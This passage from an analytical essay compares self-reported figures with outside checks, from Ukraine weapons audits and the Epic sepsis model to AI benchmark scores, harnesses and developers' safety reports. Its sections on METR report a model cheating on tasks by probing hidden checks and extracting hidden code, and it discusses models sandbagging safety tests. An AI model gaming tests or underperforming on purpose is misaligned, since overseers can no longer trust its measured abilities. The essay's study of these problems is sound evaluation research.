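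Trott considered the Ukrainian reports unusually transparent. They listed each item's serial number, when and where Ukraine had accepted it, the receipt number from its transfer to a unit, and references to any loss report or investigation. An auditor can compare these records, which makes a false entry harder to hide. But the report he cited as evidence of dramatic improvement gave the status of just over 43 per cent of the items.

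He also objected that a sample taken on one date gives an inaccurate picture when stocks change constantly. A sample can go out of date, and the later fall in the overdue share supports him on that, but it can still be accurate for the date on which the auditors took it.

The inspector general accepted that the war made inspections difficult, but said the DoD had not met even the rules it had relaxed for wartime. That review mainly asked whether staff made the required checks. GAO's *Ukraine* (2024), published in March, pointed out that the DoD had never assessed whether its new approach protected weapons from loss or misuse. Even a complete set of Ukrainian reports would not show whether it did, because someone has to compare a sample of them with the weapons themselves.

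GAO also found that the DoD lacked clear guidance for tracking deliveries and that its delivery data might be inaccurate. If the DoD does not know exactly what arrived, it cannot tell whether a Ukrainian report has left something out. According to Army Technology, the DoD agreed with five of GAO's recommendations, partly agreed with two and rejected one. *US DoD "disagrees" with key aspect of GAO report* (Thomas, 2024) describes the rejected recommendation as a key one on end-use monitoring.

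Ukraine's incentives were mixed. A unit under attack wants to keep its missiles, so it has less reason to sell them than a commander has to collect a ghost soldier's pay. The government needed American support, so it would have had good reason to stop thefts but might have been reluctant to report them. The DoD had an interest in showing Congress that the weapons were secure.

### Evidence of diversion

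Trott wrote that there was no evidence of any illicit transfer of the tracked weapons. US European Command asked the inspector general to add a similar sentence to the summary of the January 2024 evaluation. The published summary instead says that determining whether diversion had occurred was beyond the scope of the evaluation, and that criminal investigators were still looking into allegations. This was the right choice, since auditors who have not looked for diversion should not present their lack of findings as evidence that there was none.

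By August 2024 the inspector general had still not found any systematic diversion of key weapons, according to Defense One. This is some evidence against large-scale smuggling, because investigators were working on allegations and had staff in Ukraine. It is much weaker evidence against occasional thefts, particularly from units at the front or among the poorly recorded deliveries of 2022. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Demilitarization of Damaged and Destroyed Defense Articles* (2025) covers making such items unusable, which also matters for diversion because a damaged launcher may still contain sensitive parts.

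The inspector general's team interviewed 13 of the American offices that do this monitoring in other countries, and 11 favoured using self-reporting in peacetime, mainly because it would save time and travel. The inspector general thought the idea worth studying, but noted that staff would still have to visit storage sites and check some of the weapons themselves. In peacetime they could choose those weapons at random, including ones the partner had reported as lost, and ask to see each weapon or the evidence of what had happened to it.

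## AI capability scores: developers' figures and outside tests

An inspector in Ukraine could check a report about a missile by finding the missile, but an outsider has to retest an AI system to check its accuracy. Two competent testers can get different results because they define a correct answer differently or use different settings. American hospitals ran into this problem several years ago with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

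### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Hospitals often introduce such tools without first testing them on their own patients, so they depend on the developer's accuracy figures.

The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

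*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. At the alert level examined, the model flagged 18 per cent of patients but missed 67 per cent of the 2,552 who had sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Alerts are most useful when doctors have been slow to give antibiotics, and the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis in that situation.

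Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician acted. The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. If a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, and the order raises the patient's score, an alert at 12.15 can look like a success even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan team left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was imprecise and of little use to hospitals, but he did not accuse the company of a false calculation.

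Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first model, so it did as well as Epic claimed in at least one place and worse than guessing in another. TechTarget reports that a review by researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital group, put the average at 0.65. The model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Epic's figures were therefore a poor guide to what a hospital could expect, even if they were correct for the patients and definition Epic had used.

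Epic has since revised the model. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that it had begun this work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, so the paper cannot have been the original reason. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, and hospitals can train it on their own records.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new model at three sites. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For the third column of the table, they set the alert level at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the test.

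| Health system | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 20% |

This time the outside results were about as good as the developer's or better. The old model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits, so the revision was an improvement, though most of its alerts were still false.

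Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and Currey's team left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. Counting these patients as missed would have lowered the share of cases caught at Michigan from 60 to about 42 per cent. The team disclosed the rule and its effect, but the AUC alone does not show that the rule excluded nearly a third of Michigan's cases.

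Doctors at these hospitals also saw the alerts. An alert might prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that count as signs of infection under Sepsis-3, which would make the alert look correct. The researchers found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new model came into use, so this effect was probably small.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They compared the scores for 198,494 visits at another hospital group with three established definitions of sepsis and got an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they left out predictions made after a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a common step when sepsis is suspected. Someone reporting on this model could therefore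 give any of these figures without changing the scores.

### How a language model gets its score

Testing a language model involves more choices. The tester first needs a set of questions or tasks and a way to judge success, such as known answers. Software called a harness then presents each task to the model, specifies the answer format and may provide tools, such as a program for running code. The model makes one or more attempts. Finally, a program, a person or another model marks the answers, and the tester converts the marks into a percentage.

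A developer can make favourable choices at each of these steps while reporting every result truthfully. It can leave out tasks, for example. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that developers long used to advertise their models. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of them, and OpenAI used 477 for its models from o3-mini onwards. There can be good technical reasons for this, such as tasks that won't run on a company's computers. But a model that solves 400 of the 500 tasks scores 80 per cent, and if the 23 tasks that OpenAI omitted were all among its failures, its score would rise to 84 per cent.

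The number of attempts can affect the score more. A model with a 40 per cent chance of solving each problem will score about 40 per cent on a single attempt. If the tester allows five independent attempts and counts a problem as solved when any of them succeeds, the model will score about 92 per cent. Majority voting, which takes the model's most common answer, has a smaller effect. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time on every question would score at least 68 per cent with five votes. Averaging over several attempts only makes the score less dependent on luck.

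More time to reason, better tools and a prompt written for the test can all raise a score. A developer knows which settings suit its model and can try several before it publishes. Some of this tuning is legitimate, since customers will also use the model with good settings. But the scores become misleading when readers compare them with a rival's scores from a different setup, which often happens because charts don't have room to explain the methods.

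### Epoch AI's comparison

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, checked whether these freedoms had inflated developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. For each of eight developers, it compared the published score of the best model it had tested with the score from its own runs. The models were all released between 2023 and 2025.

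| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference (points) | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
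| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is much larger than the standard error, which is the typical error that chance would cause in Epoch's score. Epoch concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. The developers reported more accurately than the auditors whom plants in Gujarat had hired.

However, the comparison would not have detected a small exaggeration, because a published score had to be about four to six points too high for the difference to be significant in Epoch's test. Epoch's standard errors also seem to include chance variation from the choice of questions. If the developer and Epoch used the same questions, that variation is the same for both, so a test that excluded it would probably have detected smaller differences.

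Six of the seven scores that developers published were higher than Epoch's. Mistral is not among the seven because it did not publish a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. If errors were equally likely in both directions, at least six of seven scores would be too high about 6% of the time. The average difference for the seven is 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.0, counting only the variation in Epoch's runs. These figures are consistent with no exaggeration, or with a habit of choosing slightly favourable settings that adds two or three points.

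GPQA also leaves a developer relatively few choices about how to run the test. The model reads a question and picks an answer, needing no tools or memory of earlier steps. Epoch tested only one model from each developer and warns that its result may not hold for other tests. The largest disputes have concerned harder mathematics, users' votes and long, multi-step tasks.

### FrontierMath and o3

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored less than 2 per cent. Epoch AI, which had created the problems, tested the publicly released o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10 per cent.

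Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, given the model more computing time or tested it on different problems. Epoch's test used a later and larger version of the problem set. OpenAI said it had adapted the released model for everyday use and speed, and ARC Prize, which runs another well-known test, confirmed that this was not the model it had tested in December. The 25 per cent figure may therefore have been accurate for a version that was never released to customers.

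OpenAI had also paid for most of FrontierMath. It owned the problems it had commissioned and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch did not disclose OpenAI's involvement until around the time of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and it withheld the solutions to 50 of them so that it could check.

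The later score is some evidence that OpenAI kept its word, because a model that had learned the solutions would probably have solved more than a tenth of the problems. Access could still have helped OpenAI in subtler ways, for instance by letting its researchers see which methods worked on such problems. Epoch was not entirely independent either, since OpenAI had been its customer. Models have since improved so much that the original gap matters little. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

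### Llama 4 and the LMArena leaderboard

LMArena ranks models by popularity. Visitors to its website type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The votes should be hard to manipulate because the voters have no stake in the companies that make the models.

In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised an LMArena rating that put one of them, Maverick, second on the leaderboard. Visitors to LMArena had voted on an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, as the announcement mentioned in small print. The version that the public could download ranked about 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

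The votes were genuine, but readers naturally assumed they applied to the model Meta was releasing. A French captain who filled his ranks with hired men for the muster relied on a similar assumption. The captain hid the substitution, whereas Meta disclosed it, though not very prominently.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately on LMArena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and chance typically moved a rating by 10 points, the highest-rated one would still appear about 20 points better than it was. The paper also argued that the large companies received much more of the voting data, which they could use to train models that visitors would like.

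LMArena's operators replied that their policy on advance testing was public and that any company could use it. They disputed some of the paper's figures, including the share of open models on the site. They also objected that the paper's simulations treated a company's model versions as equally good, when a company would normally try different versions to find the best one.

A company that tests 27 versions and releases the best one may well get a better model, but part of that version's high rating will usually be luck. LMArena can remove that part by discarding the early votes and rating the released version on new ones. This would not help if the company had trained the model to please LMArena's visitors at the expense of other users.

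### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple but unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number that people needed.

In July 2026 OpenAI complained about how ARC Prize had tested its GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 7.8 per cent on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it. On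 the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI made this comparison itself, on games anyone could practise on, and had an interest in the result. But ARC Prize later found the same effect in its own tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores on hidden games with each of two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features the developer designed for its model, much as OpenAI had asked. The rows show how much reasoning the testers told Astra to do.

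| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest with the Standard harness. Its best score with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 with the Standard harness. Choosing the best row hardly affects the Provider Adapter result, because all six scores are within about three points of each other. The Standard harness scores vary widely, and Astra did worse with low reasoning effort than with none. Chance may explain part of that oddity, because ARC Prize does not average its scores over several runs.

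ARC Prize ran both tests and both scores are right, so an outsider could not have discovered this difference by checking whether OpenAI had copied its score correctly. Which score to use depends on the question. A customer who will run Astra with OpenAI's software needs the score obtained with that software, while comparing models from different companies requires testing them all under the same conditions. ARC Prize also argues that a model with truly general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness.

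OpenAI's argument has some merit even for comparisons, because a common harness can suit one company's models better than another's. But if every developer supplies its own harness, developers can again make choices that favour their own models, and the scores partly reflect the software around the model.

The clearest mistake was to compare scores from different harnesses. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology news site TNW, points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8 per cent on the Standard harness. TNW admits that it did the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still eight times Sol's score. OpenAI's launch announcement used the 99.9 per cent score as evidence that Astra had reached the limit of the test.

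Other companies' models might also score higher with a different harness. Strands Agents, which makes software for running models, says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16 per cent officially. Strands is advertising its own product, and the two scores probably come from different tasks, because outsiders normally have access only to the public games. But if the claim is even roughly right, a ranking based on Astra with its own harness and Opus 5 with the standard one would be weak evidence of which model is better.

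### When the model cheats

In June 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure how long a programming task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR gives a model more than 100 tasks that take skilled people from a few minutes to about a day, and records which ones it completes. From these results it estimates the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

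Sol often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate answers that revealed information about the secret checks on its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Its estimate for Sol depended on how it scored these attempts.

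| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure probably understates what Sol can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut. Counting the attempts as successes credits it with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that are most useful to METR for measuring a strong model, and the resulting interval is so wide that the 71-hour figure is not very informative.

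METR's usual rule has the advantage of being consistent with its earlier results. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. But if Sol cheats more than older models, the rule lowers its score more than theirs, so even this comparison is doubtful. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats. It did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

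METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other, self-reported test scores that OpenAI had shared with it. In relying on those scores, METR was somewhat like an adviser in Vietnam who could not visit a hamlet and asked the district chief about it. Unlike many of those advisers, METR told its readers where the information came from. The scores could be biased upward or downward, since a developer may prefer low scores for dangerous abilities.

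OpenAI's legal and communications staff had the right to review and approve METR's report. METR says the review checked for confidential material and changed none of the report's conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Verified scores

ARC Prize introduced a certification programme, ARC Prize Verified, in November 2025. It said that self-reported and third-party scores differed in their choice of tasks, prompts and other details, so they could not be compared fairly (ARC Prize, 2025). Under the programme, a score counts as verified only if ARC Prize has measured it on its hidden tasks.

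Hidden tasks matter because a developer can adapt a system to public ones, deliberately or not. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* compares scores on public and hidden tasks from the first version of the test. The system that won the 2020 competition scored 39 per cent on the public tasks and 17 per cent on the hidden ones. Claude 3.5 fell from 21 to 14 per cent and GPT-4o from 9 to 5, while another competitor's system rose from 42 to 43. ARC Prize acknowledges that the hidden tasks in that version were harder, so practice on the public ones does not fully explain the falls.

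The current rules, which ARC Prize publishes as its testing policy, cover most of the choices described above:

- ARC Prize runs the test itself with software that anyone can inspect, and labels each result with the harness it used.
- Models get no extra tools unless the published settings say so, and never a web search, which could leak the hidden tasks.
- Companies whose models take the test must agree not to keep the data.
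- ARC Prize publishes the result within 30 days of a model's public release, or of the end of the test if the model is already public. A sponsor cannot delay it.
- Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about its models.
- If a company manipulates its results, ARC Prize can remove them, say so publicly and bar the company from future tests.

The publication rule is particularly useful because it prevents a company from commissioning a test and burying a bad result, as long as the company goes on to release the model. Under the policy, the evaluations are also not meant for improving a model, so companies should not expect repeated rounds of testing like those that Singh and Nan's paper criticised.

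ARC Prize's testing still has some weaknesses. To test a commercial model, it has to send the hidden tasks to the company's computers, and it admits that some may leak over time. It tries to limit leaks through contracts and by releasing a new version of the test about once a year. It also chooses which models to test and relies on a single run. Its policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but the costs it reported for Astra ranged from $17,332 to $49,791. Either the cap does not apply to these totals or ARC Prize made an exception for Astra.

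The more familiar problem is funding from AI companies. ARC Prize announced donations from five of them on the same day as the certification programme. It says that donors get no influence over the tests and no access to hidden tasks, and it names its donors publicly. This is better than the old system in Gujarat because a company that dislikes its ARC-AGI score cannot switch to a more lenient tester of the same benchmark, although a donor can stop donating. An academic panel reviews ARC Prize's methods but does not check individual results.

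### Proposals for common test runners

ARC Prize covers only its own tests, while a developer may announce a model with scores on a dozen others. In 2026, people who work on evaluations proposed that outside organisations run all the tests whose results appear in a model's launch announcement. The developer would give these organisations access to the model at least a week before release. They would test it with a standard harness and, if the developer wished, also with the developer's own harness, and publish both scores at the launch. The organisations would be non-profits with several funders, so that no single funder could threaten their survival, and AI companies would have no seats on their boards.

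Until such organisations exist, the companies could agree on a common method for each public test and publish a joint report on their current and older models. This would be cheaper and quicker, and it would make the scores easier to compare, though each company would still be measuring its own models.

The full proposal would remove much of the freedom to choose settings after seeing the results. Running every test in a single week would be difficult, especially for long tasks like METR's, where someone has to check for cheating before calculating a score. Developers may also have little reason to join while flattering comparisons help them, unless governments and large customers refuse to buy models without outside scores.

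Solving two of the problems in this section would require additional rules. In the proposal's usual form, the developer tells the testers which tests to run, so the developer could still leave out tests it expects to do badly on. A fixed list of tests for every model would prevent this. The testers would also have to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers receive. A difference between the two was the main problem with Llama 4 and probably part of the problem with o3. The testers could check by rerunning a random sample of the tasks on the public version soon after its release.

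## Safety tests and incident records supplied by AI developers

When a developer tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, it usually benefits from a low score, which lets it release the model with fewer safeguards. An Afghan battalion that wanted to keep its mentors had a similar reason to look less capable than it was.

Developers publish safety test results in system cards, which are released with new models, and in longer risk reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that these documents build trust and let outsiders examine the methods, but recommends more openness where reporting is still limited. Outsiders need to know the methods because a low score can have several causes.

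### How a model gets a low score

If a model succeeds at a dangerous task, the tester knows that it can do the task, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, points out that a model may fail because it lacks an important tool, gives up too early or puts its answer in the wrong format. Users can fix all these problems after release. A developer can therefore get a reassuring score through carelessness, and has little reason to look for the mistake.

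The number of attempts affects safety test results, as it does advertised scores. Anthropic once planned to allow ten attempts at each task and count one success as a pass, because it expected that a model with a 10 per cent success rate could easily be improved. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic and OpenAI later gave their models only one attempt at AI research tasks.

A model might also do badly on purpose when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging. This would mislead the developer as well as everyone else. A 2026 essay on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that developers' safety assessments are less reliable than their system cards suggest. It says that models can probably tell when someone is testing their ability to act covertly, and that testers may not be drawing out their full ability. The essay does not show that any particular model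 sandbagged.

Developers do not always want their models to score low on tests of dangerous capabilities. A warning that a model is dangerously capable can impress investors, and a company caught understating a danger may lose more than it gained by releasing the model early.

### Three comparisons from 2025

Stein-Perlman collected three cases in which a different method produced a much higher score.

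| Test | First score | Later or outside score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) on research-engineering tasks | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) | The tester and the set-up |
| One set of Meta's cyber tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers used better elicitation |
| Google DeepMind's test of AI research ability | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | The model got several attempts |

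The first pair comes closest to a fair comparison because Anthropic and METR tested the same model on the same subset of METR's tasks, but Anthropic said its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, though he allows that there may have been a good reason for the difference. A score of 0 on these tasks means no improvement on the code the model started with, and 1 means matching an expert's reference solution. The gap of 0.30 shows how much the set-up can affect scores, but without an explanation from Anthropic, it is unclear how much of the gap was due to weak effort.

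Anthropic's next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.24 in the company's own test. The difference between the two testers' results was therefore ten times the difference between the two models. If Anthropic's set-up lowered both models' scores equally, its figures could still correctly show that the newer model was slightly better. But they would be a poor guide to whether either model was close to a dangerous level, which a safety test is supposed to establish.

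Stein-Perlman says Meta was right that its model did not have dangerous cyber abilities. But Meta's test did not support that conclusion, since a more dangerous model could have received the same reassuring score. His summary does not give the tools or the number of attempts in either version of the test, so readers cannot tell from it which change mattered most.

DeepMind's two scores measure different things, so the first was not necessarily wrong. If each attempt either succeeded or failed, a model with a 15 per cent chance of success would have about a 73 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Which figure is more useful depends on the danger, because someone using a model for research can often run it several times and keep the best result, while an intruder whose first failure sets off an alarm may not get a second attempt.

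Stein-Perlman calls his three examples "cherry-picked" and says a systematic analysis is impossible because developers publish too little about their elicitation. The examples are good evidence that a safety-test score can be far too low, but they cannot show how often this happens or by how much on average. He also concludes that models' true abilities are substantially greater than developers report, which may be correct but needs more evidence. Epoch AI's comparison of advertised science scores was more systematic.

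### High scores and unexplained thresholds

A developer can also publish a high score and still conclude that the model is safe. OpenAI reported four biology tests of its model o3. According to Stein-Perlman, o3 did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI placed the model below its "high" risk threshold, but warned that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The company did not explain what result would have put o3 over the threshold.

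The other companies' explanations had similar gaps. DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for dangerous knowledge but did not compare the results with human experts' scores. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on three simulated networks, two of which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already broken into. It said that Opus 4 had "generally higher performance" than the older model but gave no score for Opus 4.

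A developer can also drop a threshold once a model has passed it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said that one biology test had become too easy to be useful for ruling out danger. Its report on Claude 4 omitted this caveat and classed the models as below the threshold. Stein-Perlman accepts that some such changes may be justified, but readers cannot judge them unless the developer gives its reasons.

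One reader of his post defended very high thresholds. Tests at the time did not require a model to remember material over long periods or to learn as it worked, so a high score might be weak evidence of its usefulness in a real laboratory. This is a fair point, but it makes low scores weak evidence too, so a developer that relies on it should not cite low scores on the same tests as proof of safety.

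### System cards and outside reviews in 2026

By 2026 some of the most important disputes were about a different danger, that AI models might speed up the development of more powerful models so much that nobody could make them safe in time. Anthropic had set a threshold to give early warning of this. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

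METR thought a survey of Anthropic's own staff provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. In its argument, Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it.

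In August, Anthropic published another risk report, in which it acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster but did not yet believe that the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR examined a private version of the report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already. It also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

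Anthropic estimated in its system cards how much faster its models were improving than before. Mowshowitz (2026) sets out the sequence in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
| METR's November assessment | About 1.9 times |

These figures are consistent, because the first is a lower limit and METR's 95 per cent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes the figure in the second card. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its estimate was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released. The Haiku card could therefore have been accurate for the models it covered and still have understated the company's current pace, because it lacked results that only Anthropic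 could supply.

METR did its own analysis but used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. Any bias in the company's index would therefore affect METR's estimate too. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow. It therefore gave a wider overall range, from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was probably not looking for a high figure.

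In the August report, Anthropic estimated how fast its research went compared with the same research without AI. METR's 1.9 instead compares the recent pace with the pace before October 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but with great uncertainty. The 1.9 alone is therefore not enough to show that the August statement was wrong. METR's criticism of the report rests on a wider set of evidence, much of which Anthropic withheld from publication.

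Employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal polls, those who used the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If AI lets someone do half of a job 12 times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times faster. In that case, the employees could have been right about the tasks they had in mind and still have given a figure more than six times too high for the company's overall progress.

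METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Although METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, readers often cannot see why METR disagreed with Anthropic.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

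Some questions cannot be answered without a developer's internal records. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argued that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside the companies. In September the company introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude performs.

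The index uses a scale from Epoch AI. At the lowest level, AL0, people work without AI. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it works without human involvement. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude collaborated on at least 64 per cent. Anthropic did not find full autonomy in any area it measured.

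Anthropic used its own models to assign these levels. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), the company acknowledged difficulties including the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI judge AI's work. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is particularly important because so much of the work is close to it. If Claude really led 20 per cent of the tasks and collaborated on 72 per cent, rating one in twelve of the collaborative tasks a level too high would raise the index to 26 per cent.

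A constant error of this kind is unlikely to explain the whole rise since February. If Claude had already been collaborating on most tasks then, the same rater would have moved several per cent of the work to AL4, but the index showed less than 1 per cent. The rise would be less certain if a different model made the later ratings, or if the August tasks were closer to the boundary. The result also depends on how Anthropic divides research into tasks and weights them.

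A fairly simple check would be for people outside the company to grade a random sample of the tasks without seeing the model's ratings. The difference between their grades and the model's would show whether the index was too high or too low. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let embedded outside evaluators monitor the index. METR's November assessment offers some indirect evidence that there was no AL5 work, since staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance and not through fully autonomous contributions. But those staff worked for the company that had published the index.

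It is unclear whether Anthropic would want the index to be high or low. A high figure could strengthen the case for regulation, but it could also persuade investors that Claude is unusually useful. The index also does not measure speed, because Claude might lead a quarter of the tasks without removing the delays that hold up the rest.

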